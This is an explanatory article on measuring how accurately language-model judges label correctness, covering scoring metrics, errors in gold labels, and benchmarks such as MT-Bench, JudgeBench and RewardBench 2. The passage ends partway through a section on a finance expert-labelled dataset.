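# How accurately language models label correctness in facts, code, mathematics and expert domains

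## What a correctness label is and how a labeller is scored

A correctness label is a verdict on whether an answer is right. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give such verdicts on exam answers, factual claims, computer programs and mathematical proofs. A model used this way is called a judge model, or judge, and the model or person whose answer it judges is called the candidate. To measure how often a judge is correct, researchers compare its verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts they treat as true, and summarize the comparison as a score. The score can be misleading because gold labels contain mistakes and because a useless judge can score very well under some scoring methods.

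### Correctness and preference

Suppose someone asks whether 221 is a prime number and gets this reply: "Yes. If 221 were not prime, it would have a prime factor below 15, because its square root is just under 15. But 221 is odd, its digits add up to 5, it ends in 1, and dividing it by 7 or by 11 leaves a remainder. So 221 is prime." The method is sound and every statement about division is true, but the conclusion is wrong. The reply skips 13, and 13 × 17 = 221, so answering "no" without any explanation would have been correct.

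A reader who sees both replies may well prefer the long one because it explains itself. That choice is a preference label, and here it contradicts the correctness label. Preference labels make sense for tone or helpfulness, and researchers have built benchmarks on them, but a judge can match them without checking anything. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) lists response length, presentation order and the model family behind an answer as cues that can bias several judges in the same direction, regardless of the answer's merits.

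Unlike the answer to whether 221 is prime, a preference also depends on who is asked. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had one model rate 1,600 news summaries that two groups of people had already rated for quality. The model's ratings correlated at 0.55 on average with those of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowd workers. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the rest of the group's, so the workers were not answering at random. They were responding to something that the model's ratings largely did not reflect. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in a broader collection of graded datasets, where all eleven models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. A model's agreement with humans is therefore hard to interpret without knowing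 which humans gave the ratings.

### How a judge gets the question

In single grading, the judge grades one answer at a time, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In pairwise grading, it compares two answers and picks one. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), single grading estimates the share of a candidate's answers that are right, while pairwise grading normally estimates how often one candidate beats another. Pairwise grading can also measure correctness if the researcher pairs a right answer with a wrong one and asks for the right one. The judge can then rely on exactly one answer being right, which it can't do in single grading, and random guessing would score 50%.

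Pairwise grading introduces position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was off by 19 points. Asking Qwen the same questions again would not have revealed its bias, because it gave nearly the same verdicts on every run.

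A judge may also get a reference answer to compare with the candidate's answer. This turns much of the job into matching, though it helps less where many different answers can be right. In reference-free judging, the judge has to rely on its own view of what is correct, which can bias its scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

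### Where gold labels come from

Researchers usually get their gold labels in one of four ways.

- Experts read real model outputs and label them. This is slow, and experts overlook errors. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, estimate that labelling five models' feedback on 366 faulty student programs took 200 person-hours.
- Researchers reuse an existing answer key. Keys contain mistakes too: *LazyMem* (2026) reports 19 questions with wrong gold answers in LoCoMo, a benchmark for the memory of AI agents.
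- A computer runs code against tests. A program can pass them all and still fail on an input that no test covers.
- Researchers plant errors in correct answers, so that they know exactly what is wrong. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make unprompted, or simply different in kind.

### The scores

A judge's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Some papers swap the names. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) counts an accepted but flawed proof as a false negative, so it is worth checking the definitions before comparing figures.

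Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

If a judge accepts all of 100 answers, 90 of which are right, its accuracy and precision are both 90%. But it accepts 100% of the right answers and rejects 0% of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 50%, the expected score for random guessing.

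Real judges come close to this. Jain and colleagues had 14 models, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, check feedback on student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so missing most of it barely lowered their accuracy. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid feedback and rejected exactly 25% of the invalid feedback would score about 91% accuracy and 60.5% balanced accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback of any model (53.5%) and accepted the least valid feedback (83.8%). With the same share of invalid feedback, that gives roughly 82% accuracy and 69% balanced accuracy, so choosing by accuracy would mean passing over the model that was best at catching mistakes.

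Cohen's kappa tackles the same problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each kept its overall share of "right" verdicts but assigned them at random. The judge that accepts everything marks 100% of answers "right", and 90% of the gold labels are "right", so chance agreement is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

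Macro-F1 takes another route. An F1 score combines, for one label, the share of that label's true cases which the judge finds and the share of its uses of the label which are correct. For the label "right" it is

F1 = 2 × right accepted / (2 × right accepted + wrong accepted + right rejected)

and for the label "wrong" the formula has "wrong rejected" in place of "right accepted". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The table sets the judge that accepts everything beside a more useful one, which rejects 8 of the 10 wrong answers at the price of rejecting 12 of the 90 right ones.

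| Score | Accepts everything | Rejects 8 wrong and 12 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 13% |
| Precision | 90% | 97.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Accuracy is the only overall score here that favours the useless judge.

Kappa changes with the mix of labels, even when a judge's error rates stay the same. If the useful judge graded 50 right and 50 wrong answers with the same two error rates, its kappa would rise from 0.46 to 0.67. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappas across studies. On MT-Bench, a preference benchmark, Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label 84.9% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.511. Correcting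 for chance cannot explain the whole gap, because 84.9% agreement on two equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie.

Some tasks call for grades, say 1 to 5, instead of a yes or no. For these, quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. On a five-point scale, the penalty for a one-grade miss is a sixteenth of the penalty for a miss across the whole scale, and the penalty for a two-grade miss is a quarter of it. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the total observed penalty to the total expected by chance. The weighting can change the score considerably. In *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, Li, Gao and Yu (2023) computed an ordinary kappa of 0.57 and a quadratic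 one of 0.75 from the same 31 medical ratings.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low or misleadingly high. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of models that extract legal reasoning from court decisions, two sets of grades for the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Yet quadratic weighted kappa was −0.11, worse than chance, because nearly all the grades were the same, which made chance agreement very high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often statistical tests on a judge's grades find a difference between two systems when none exists. On rating scales, that risk was still high at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.90 and returned to its normal level only above 0.99. A small, consistent bias towards one system hardly lowers kappa, but its effect adds up over many answers.

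### From error rates to a candidate's score

People mostly use judges to measure candidates, so it matters what a judge's errors do to the result. If a share t of a candidate's answers is truly right, the judge will on average report

reported share = t × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − t) × false positive rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%. This judge overstates a candidate's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. A candidate with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60%, and one with 90% scores 84%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24. With a judge that accepts every answer, both would score 100% and the gap would disappear.

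The shrinkage factor is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, here 0.6, and it always equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) give this as their main argument for choosing judges by that score. In 75.2% of 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked candidates best, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulation drew error rates evenly from 0 to 100%, which includes judges far worse than any that people use, so the order of the scores is more informative than the percentages. Balanced accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so the false positive rate is more useful to someone who relies on a judge to keep faulty code out of a product.

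Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for t, as Lee and colleagues recommend. They estimate the rates from a human-labelled sample and treat the human labels as correct.

### When the gold labels are wrong

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates computed from imperfect human labels measure agreement with the annotator rather than correctness.

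How imperfect are the labels? When two experts have labelled the same answers, their agreement gives an estimate. On a right-or-wrong question they agree if both are correct or if both are mistaken. If each errs with probability p, independently of the other, then

agreement = (1 − p)² + p²

In the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs with expert labels, two experts agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, put that figure into the equation and get a p of about 5%. (The equation's second solution, 95%, would describe experts who are almost always wrong.) They give the agreement a margin of error of 2.6 points either way, which corresponds to a p between about 3.6% and 6.5%. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites higher disagreement between experts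 in some medical research, up to 25%. Under the same assumption, disagreement of 25% would mean that each expert errs about 15% of the time.

Now score a judge against one such expert. If the judge's true accuracy is a, its verdict matches the label when both are correct or both are mistaken, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

If 5% of the labels are wrong (p = 5%), a perfect judge scores 95%, and a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. An expert who is right 95% of the time scores about 90% against a colleague's labels, which matches the agreement figure. A judge that scores 90% against these labels would therefore have a true accuracy of about 94%, close to that of the experts.

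An expert's labelling mistakes lower a judge's measured balanced accuracy far more when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right and the expert mislabels 5% of each kind. The expert then marks 140 answers as wrong, of which 95 are wrong and 45 are right. A perfect judge accepts those 45, so its measured false positive rate is 45 / 140, or 32%. Its measured accuracy is still 95%, but its balanced accuracy drops to 84%. Foody makes the general point that error rates depend on how common each class is when the labels contain mistakes, but not when the labels are perfect.

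The estimate of p assumes that the two experts make their mistakes independently. In the Open Proof Corpus, most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and an error that one expert overlooks is probably harder than average for the next expert to see. When both miss it, they agree, and their agreement counts as evidence of reliability. Suppose that two experts both mislabel the hardest 5% of answers and each mislabel 5% of the rest, independently. They agree 91% of the time, so the equation again puts p at about 5%, although each expert is wrong almost 10% of the time.

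The formula for measured accuracy assumes in addition that the judge's mistakes are independent of the expert's. Without that assumption it becomes

measured accuracy = a − p + 2s

where s is the share of all answers on which judge and expert are both mistaken. Take a judge that is right 90% of the time and an expert who errs on 5% of answers. If they never err together, the judge measures 85%. If the judge repeats every one of the expert's mistakes, it measures 95%. The break-even point is easy to find: a judge looks better than it is as soon as it repeats more than half of the expert's mistakes. Medical testing has the same problem. In a worked example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96%, because it tends to miss the same patients as the test it is compared with.

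Models share mistakes with each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine model judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. There is less evidence on how often models share mistakes with human experts. Bavaresco and colleagues concede that humans and models may look aligned because similar biases affect both. A fluent proof with a small gap in the middle, for example, could get past either.

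Having experts re-examine the items where the judge and the gold label disagree catches only the labelling errors that the judge did not repeat. Errors that both made go unreviewed, so these corrections can only raise the judge's score. Asking more reviewers whether they support the existing label may not help either. Yang and colleagues prove that when reviewers share a persistent bias, a method that treats each approval as independent evidence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They also work out when a reviewer can settle whether the existing label is correct by producing a new label instead of just checking the old one.

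## JudgeBench and how it differs from preference benchmarks

The first widely used tests of judge models compared their verdicts with the preferences of human readers. By 2023, GPT-4 agreed with readers about as often as readers agreed with each other, and researchers began to rank chatbots by its verdicts. JudgeBench, released in 2024, instead tests whether a judge can pick the right answer from a pair in which only one is right. GPT-4o, a later model in the same series as GPT-4, scored close to 50% on it.

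### Agreement with human preferences

MT-Bench is a list of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and every question has a follow-up. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had six models answer them. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, read the answers in pairs and picked the better one or declared a tie, and GPT-4 did the same. The researchers also set up Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a request, read the replies of two unnamed models and vote for one.

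"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" defined agreement as the chance that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen human give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, including every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. With ties as a third possible verdict, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 matched the voter 87% of the time without ties and 64% with them.

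Agreement also depends on the gap in quality between the two models being compared. It ranged from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better, so a benchmark made up mostly of uneven pairs would make any judge look better than it is.

None of these votes recorded whether an answer was right. Zheng and colleagues concede that they combine accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single measure. They also tested GPT-4 on correctness alone, showing it two weak models' answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials it called a wrong answer correct, sometimes on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it write a solution beforehand, and then showing it that solution as a reference answer, cut them to 3, although some of MT-Bench's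 reference answers are wrong. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the same judge had matched human preferences as well as humans did.

AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark from 2023, made the process cheaper still. GPT-4 Turbo compares a candidate's answers to 805 instructions with its own answers, and the candidate's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) validated the benchmark in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by comparing its ranking of models with Chatbot Arena's, and the correlation was 0.94. This is a weaker test of a judge than agreement on single answers, because the judge's mistakes can cancel out over 805 comparisons.

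Despite the high correlation, the judge also had a large bias toward longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the candidate's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and recomputed the win rates. The range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena rose to 0.98. But they acknowledge that Arena voters may respond to surface features more than to factuality. A judge that predicts those votes better is therefore not necessarily better at spotting errors.

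### Style against correctness

By 2024, papers that reported little besides preference scores were claiming that their methods improved models' reasoning and accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such scores justify those claims, using Arena-Hard-Auto, a preference benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge compares each model's answers with GPT-4's.

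They asked each judge for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on five criteria, then measured how closely each criterion followed the overall score across candidates. Averaged over four judges, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. This doesn't establish that style drives the verdict, because a judge that forms one general impression and reports it under several headings would produce much the same numbers. The correlation for correctness is also fairly high.

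Their other experiment is more convincing because it changes the answers. The researchers took the top-scoring candidate's responses and made them worse in one way at a time. For the "wrong" version, they changed one important fact in each response by hand, for example by turning "always" into "never". For the other versions, they instructed a model to rewrite the text without changing the facts.

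| Change to the responses | Fall in the candidate's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because altering one fact is a smaller change than altering the tone throughout. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model. It may have missed the errors, or noticed them and given them little weight, and the experiment doesn't show which. Either way, a candidate could be wrong about something important in every answer and lose only an eighth of its score.

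Feuer and colleagues also compared how different benchmarks score eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM, two benchmarks with known answers, correlated at 0.94, and the preference benchmarks Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena at 0.81. Correlations between the two kinds of benchmark were lower, from 0.40 to 0.68. This fits their argument, but with only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

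These results are for judges from 2024, and the best judges have changed since. *RM-Bench* (2024) pairs better and worse answers in several styles, so that the worse answer is sometimes more elaborate. It was built for reward models, which give each answer a numerical score and are mainly used to train other models. On pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate, the best reward model of 2024 picked the right answer only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in coding, compared with 50% for guessing.

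*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer judges on a sample of RM-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 91.8% when the two answers shared a style and 90.1% when the style favoured the worse one. A recent reward model from Skywork fell from 87.3% to 70.6%. GPT-6 had an advantage because it was instructed to put factual correctness first and to ignore length and confident style, while the reward model received no instructions. Still, a strong judge with a clear instruction can now largely resist misleading style.

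### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, start from an order of priorities. A judge should first ask whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if the responses are equal on both counts. When someone asks for the capital of Spain, for instance, "1+1=2" is a true reply but should lose to "Barcelona", which is at least an attempt to answer. To test the middle step, they needed pairs in which correctness was the main difference, and they made them as follows:

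1. They took hard questions from existing datasets that come with an answer key or a set of tests.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times.
3. A program checked each response. Because such programs can reject a right answer over a formatting slip, GPT-4o mini checked it as well, and the researchers dropped responses on which the two checks disagreed.
4. They discarded questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. From the rest, they paired a right response with a wrong one.

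JudgeBench contains 350 pairs in four categories. Of these, 154 test knowledge, using college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro; 98 test reasoning and 56 test mathematics, both using questions from LiveBench; and 42 test coding, using programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The same method works for any dataset with checkable answers, and other researchers have made similar pairs from APPS, a collection of programming problems.

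GPT-4o wrote both responses in each JudgeBench pair, which mostly removes cues about where a response came from. If a strong model had written the right response and a weak one the wrong response, a judge could have recognized the stronger model's style and picked its response without checking it. The judge might also have favoured responses from its own model family. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) found that always picking the longer response scores 46.7% on JudgeBench, slightly worse than guessing.

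The pairs are hardest for GPT-4o because the wrong responses contain mistakes that GPT-4o makes. Tan and colleagues tested this by building 270 more pairs from the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude beat GPT-4o as a judge on GPT-4o's pairs, by 64.3% to 56.6%, but lost on its own pairs, by 44.8% to 53.9%. Comparing judges is therefore unreliable when one of them wrote the responses, at least when the judges are this close in ability.

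A smaller weakness is that the program checks only the chosen option on the knowledge questions, so a response that reaches the right option through bad reasoning is labeled correct.

### What counts as a correct verdict

Every judge evaluates each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time. It gets credit if it picks the right response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. If it picks a different response each time or declares two ties, the pair counts as wrong.

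This rule changes the score expected from guessing. The 50% chance level given by Tan and colleagues applies only to a judge that guesses once and sticks to its guess. A judge that guesses separately for each verdict has to be right twice, so it scores 25%, and one that always picks the first response scores 0%. This probably explains why PandaLM, an early judge model, scored only 13%.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
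|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked only for a verdict | 44.2% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, writes its own answer first | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes its own answer first | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini at high effort, writes its own answer first | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

GPT-4o scored 50.9%, so it failed to pick the right response consistently in almost half of the pairs. This score is often read as proof that it was guessing, but it could equally come from a judge that recognizes the right response in half of the pairs and chooses by position in the other half. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4o's accuracy on a single showing of each pair could have been anywhere between 51% and 75%.

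OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025 that reasons at length before it answers, has the top score in the table. Its score fell to 70.6% at low reasoning effort.

Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the questions themselves. Overall, the models solved about as many questions as they judged correctly. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two rates differed more within some categories. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but picked the right program in only 64.3% of the pairs, whereas GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the mathematics problems and judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly.

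### JudgeBench in 2026

Li and colleagues ran fifteen language models on JudgeBench, most of the reasoning models at low effort. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first at 93.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.4%, and GPT-4.1 mini came last with 64.0%. Li and colleagues scored each pair in one order only, which is more lenient than JudgeBench's original rule. The difference is probably small for the best judges, because GPT-6 reversed its verdict on only 2% of pairs in their RM-Bench sample when the order changed. At that rate, the original rule would lower its score by about one point. Many other judges would lose more. According to *JudgePanel* (2026), most models trained specifically as judges still show position bias.

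JudgeBench still separates the fifteen models, whose scores span 29 points. On *RewardBench* (2024), an older collection of chosen and rejected answers covering chat, safety, coding and mathematics, the same models all scored between 87.5% and 94.3%. Two models can also rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks. A Skywork reward model beat GPT-6 on RewardBench by 94.0% to 92.5% but lost to it on JudgeBench by 71.1% to 93.1%. Nandakishore found a similar gap for a reward model from the same series, which scored 97.6% on RewardBench and 76.4% on JudgeBench.

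JudgeBench has little room left to separate the best judges. Li and colleagues had a team member re-examine the pairs that GPT-6 or JEV, a cheaper judge, got wrong, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. A language model made a second pass, and one of the paper's authors settled any disagreements. GPT-6 had missed 24 of the 350 pairs. The reviewers confirmed the label on 5 of these, sided with GPT-6 on 2, and could not say which response was better on the other 17, in some cases because both looked acceptable. GPT-6's score of 93% may therefore be close to the most that the labels allow, and a difference of a point or two between leading judges means very little.

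The same review supports the larger score gaps. JEV, which scored 78.6%, differed from GPT-6 on 69 pairs. The reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of them and with JEV on one.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six parts. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. In five of the parts, a judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

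The factuality part has 475 prompts. Some of its wrong answers are ordinary model mistakes, and others come from models told to insert subtle errors. Two language models independently rated each answer's accuracy, and the researchers labelled an answer only if both ratings matched. They also did spot checks by hand. These labels are weaker than JudgeBench's answer keys, because a judge gets credit for repeating a mistake that both labelling models made. The filter also removes answers the two models disagreed on, which are probably among the hardest to judge.

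The mathematics part is smaller, with 183 prompts from school physics to college calculus, but its labels are better. The researchers at first assumed that the answer most models gave was correct, chose one correct and three incorrect responses for each prompt, and checked every item by hand.

Different judges do well on the two parts. In the original results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% in mathematics and 75.5% in factuality. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model trained for evaluation, scored 72.7% in mathematics and 87.2% in factuality. Their averages over all six parts differ by less than three points, so anyone choosing a judge for one kind of question would miss this difference by looking only at the average.

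Scores on RewardBench 2 look low next to those on JudgeBench partly because of the format. Nandakishore found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, picked the best of four answers 73.2% of the time, and 82.7% when the same material was split into pairs. GPT-6 scored 75% in Li and colleagues' test, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. The test's 100 prompts are too few to show how far the strongest judges are from the maximum score, and label errors may account for some of the misses.

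Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores. The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train a language model. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results.

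### The two kinds of benchmark side by side

| | Preference benchmarks | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2, factuality and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Votes by readers | Answer keys and program tests | Two models in agreement (factuality); majority answer plus a check by hand (mathematics) |
| Role of style | Part of what readers vote on | Mostly removed, since one model wrote both responses | Can still give clues, since the benchmark draws on 20 models |
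| What a high score supports | Predicting which answers or models people will like | Finding the right response when exactly one of two is right | Finding the best of several answers |
| Room left at the top | Little since 2023, when GPT-4 matched human agreement | Little for the best judges, plenty for small ones | Unclear for the newest judges |

Readers disagree with each other, which limits how often a model can agree with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% on MT-Bench in 2026, about the same as GPT-4's 85% three years earlier. But progress is clear on JudgeBench, where Gemini scored 87.4%, more than GPT-4o could have scored in 2024 even if it had been shown each pair only once.

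A judge with a high JudgeBench score reliably ranks a right response above a wrong one, but it may still accept both when it grades them separately, so the score does not measure its false positive rate.

### The case for preference benchmarks

Many requests have no answer key. One MT-Bench question, for example, asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. A post could contain a factual error, but nobody could list all the good posts in advance, and two error-free posts can differ greatly in quality. For such requests, the most direct test is to ask readers which answer they prefer.

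Tests of correctness also miss differences that users notice at once. Zheng and colleagues give the example of two models that both correctly said what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. When the user asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, one model repeated itself about the money supply, and the other explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. A multiple-choice test would have rated them equal. Zheng and colleagues also found that training a small model on about 3,000 good conversations raised its grade on MT-Bench, a measure of conversation quality, from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, only rose from 35.2% to 37.3%. They therefore recommend using both preference benchmarks and tests of correctness.

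This defence holds as long as people treat the scores as measures of preference, but it doesn't support claims about accuracy. JudgeBench, in turn, can't test whether a model picks the clearer of two correct responses, because it contains no such pairs.

RewardBench 2 covers one kind of question with several right answers. Its "Ties" part has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favour one right answer over another, such as red over green. Tests of judge models tend to skip this part. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves it out because it does not suit a test in which judges choose the best of four answers. Nandakishore leaves it out because the official Ties score is a weighted mixture that gives no accuracy for single questions.

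## Finance answers judged against professionals

JudgeBench takes its gold labels from exam keys and program tests. Questions that come up at work usually have neither, so an expert has to write the correct answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had professionals write answers to business and finance questions, and measured how well five models from 2024 could tell right answers from wrong ones. The models did well on questions they could answer themselves and badly on the rest, unless they had an expert's answer to compare with. The figures below come from the paper's April 2026 revision.

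### An earlier comparison with dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) also compared a judge with professionals in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, but they asked for preferences. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and two OpenAI models answered each one. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and GPT-4 said which answer was better overall. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised both of its agreement rates by 4 points, or one question in 25. Lay people agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields.

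Some disagreements were about errors. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms, and GPT-4's explanations often overlooked such problems. But the professionals also chose answers for being short or kind, so these percentages don't show how often GPT-4 missed a mistake.

### How the finance data were made

Krumdick and colleagues worked with nine analysts at a financial services company to build BFF-Bench (the Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark), a set of 80 conversations with two questions each. Most of the 160 questions require both financial knowledge and calculation, and each took about an hour to create. The analysts wrote a gold answer to every question, and reviewers checked each answer at least twice.

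The researchers added the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which come with reference answers written by GPT-4. They found that 15 of the 40 reference answers were wrong or inconsistent, and corrected them by hand. For a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), for example, GPT-4 had lost a minus sign and calculated an area of 0 instead of 3.

Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three annotators, who could see the gold answer, labelled each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". They could look up anything but could not ask a chatbot. A response with the right final answer but a wrong step counted as incorrect, though small rounding differences did not matter. Krumdick and colleagues published the labelled responses as a dataset named VERDICTS.

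All three labels matched for only 54% of the responses. The researchers dropped the 164 responses (14%) that had no majority for "correct" or "incorrect", which left 1,036. Of the dropped responses, 152 were answers to finance questions.

The estimate made for pairs of experts in the Open Proof Corpus can be extended to three annotators to gauge the accuracy of the remaining labels. If there were only two labels and each annotator independently erred with probability p, all three would agree with probability (1 − p)³ + p³. Agreement of 54% would then put p at about 19%, and the majority label would be wrong about 9% of the time. The true error rate of these labels is probably lower, because a "not sure" vote breaks unanimity without being a mistake, and because the most doubtful responses were dropped. Dropping them also made the judges' task easier than it would be in practice, where ambiguous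 answers remain.

The gold answers also contain small errors. One question gives an appraised value of $550,750,000 for some securities, but its gold answer uses $550,744,248.99. The gold answer to the follow-up question divides $183,160,000 by $550,750,000 and gets 33.24% instead of 33.26%. Neither error matters once the answer is rounded to a whole percentage. But the guidelines told annotators to treat the gold answer as right even when they found an error in it, and some of the judges saw the same gold answer. A serious error would then have affected both the annotators' grades and those judges' grades, inflating the judges' scores.

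### The main result

Five of the six candidate models also served as judges: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 34B. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, was excluded because it did not reliably give its verdicts in the required format. In pairwise grading, each judge saw 604 pairs of responses, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. It reasoned before answering, and its verdict was the majority of five runs.

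Each judge assessed answers under three conditions: with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. Krumdick and colleagues then split the questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly itself when tested as a candidate. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

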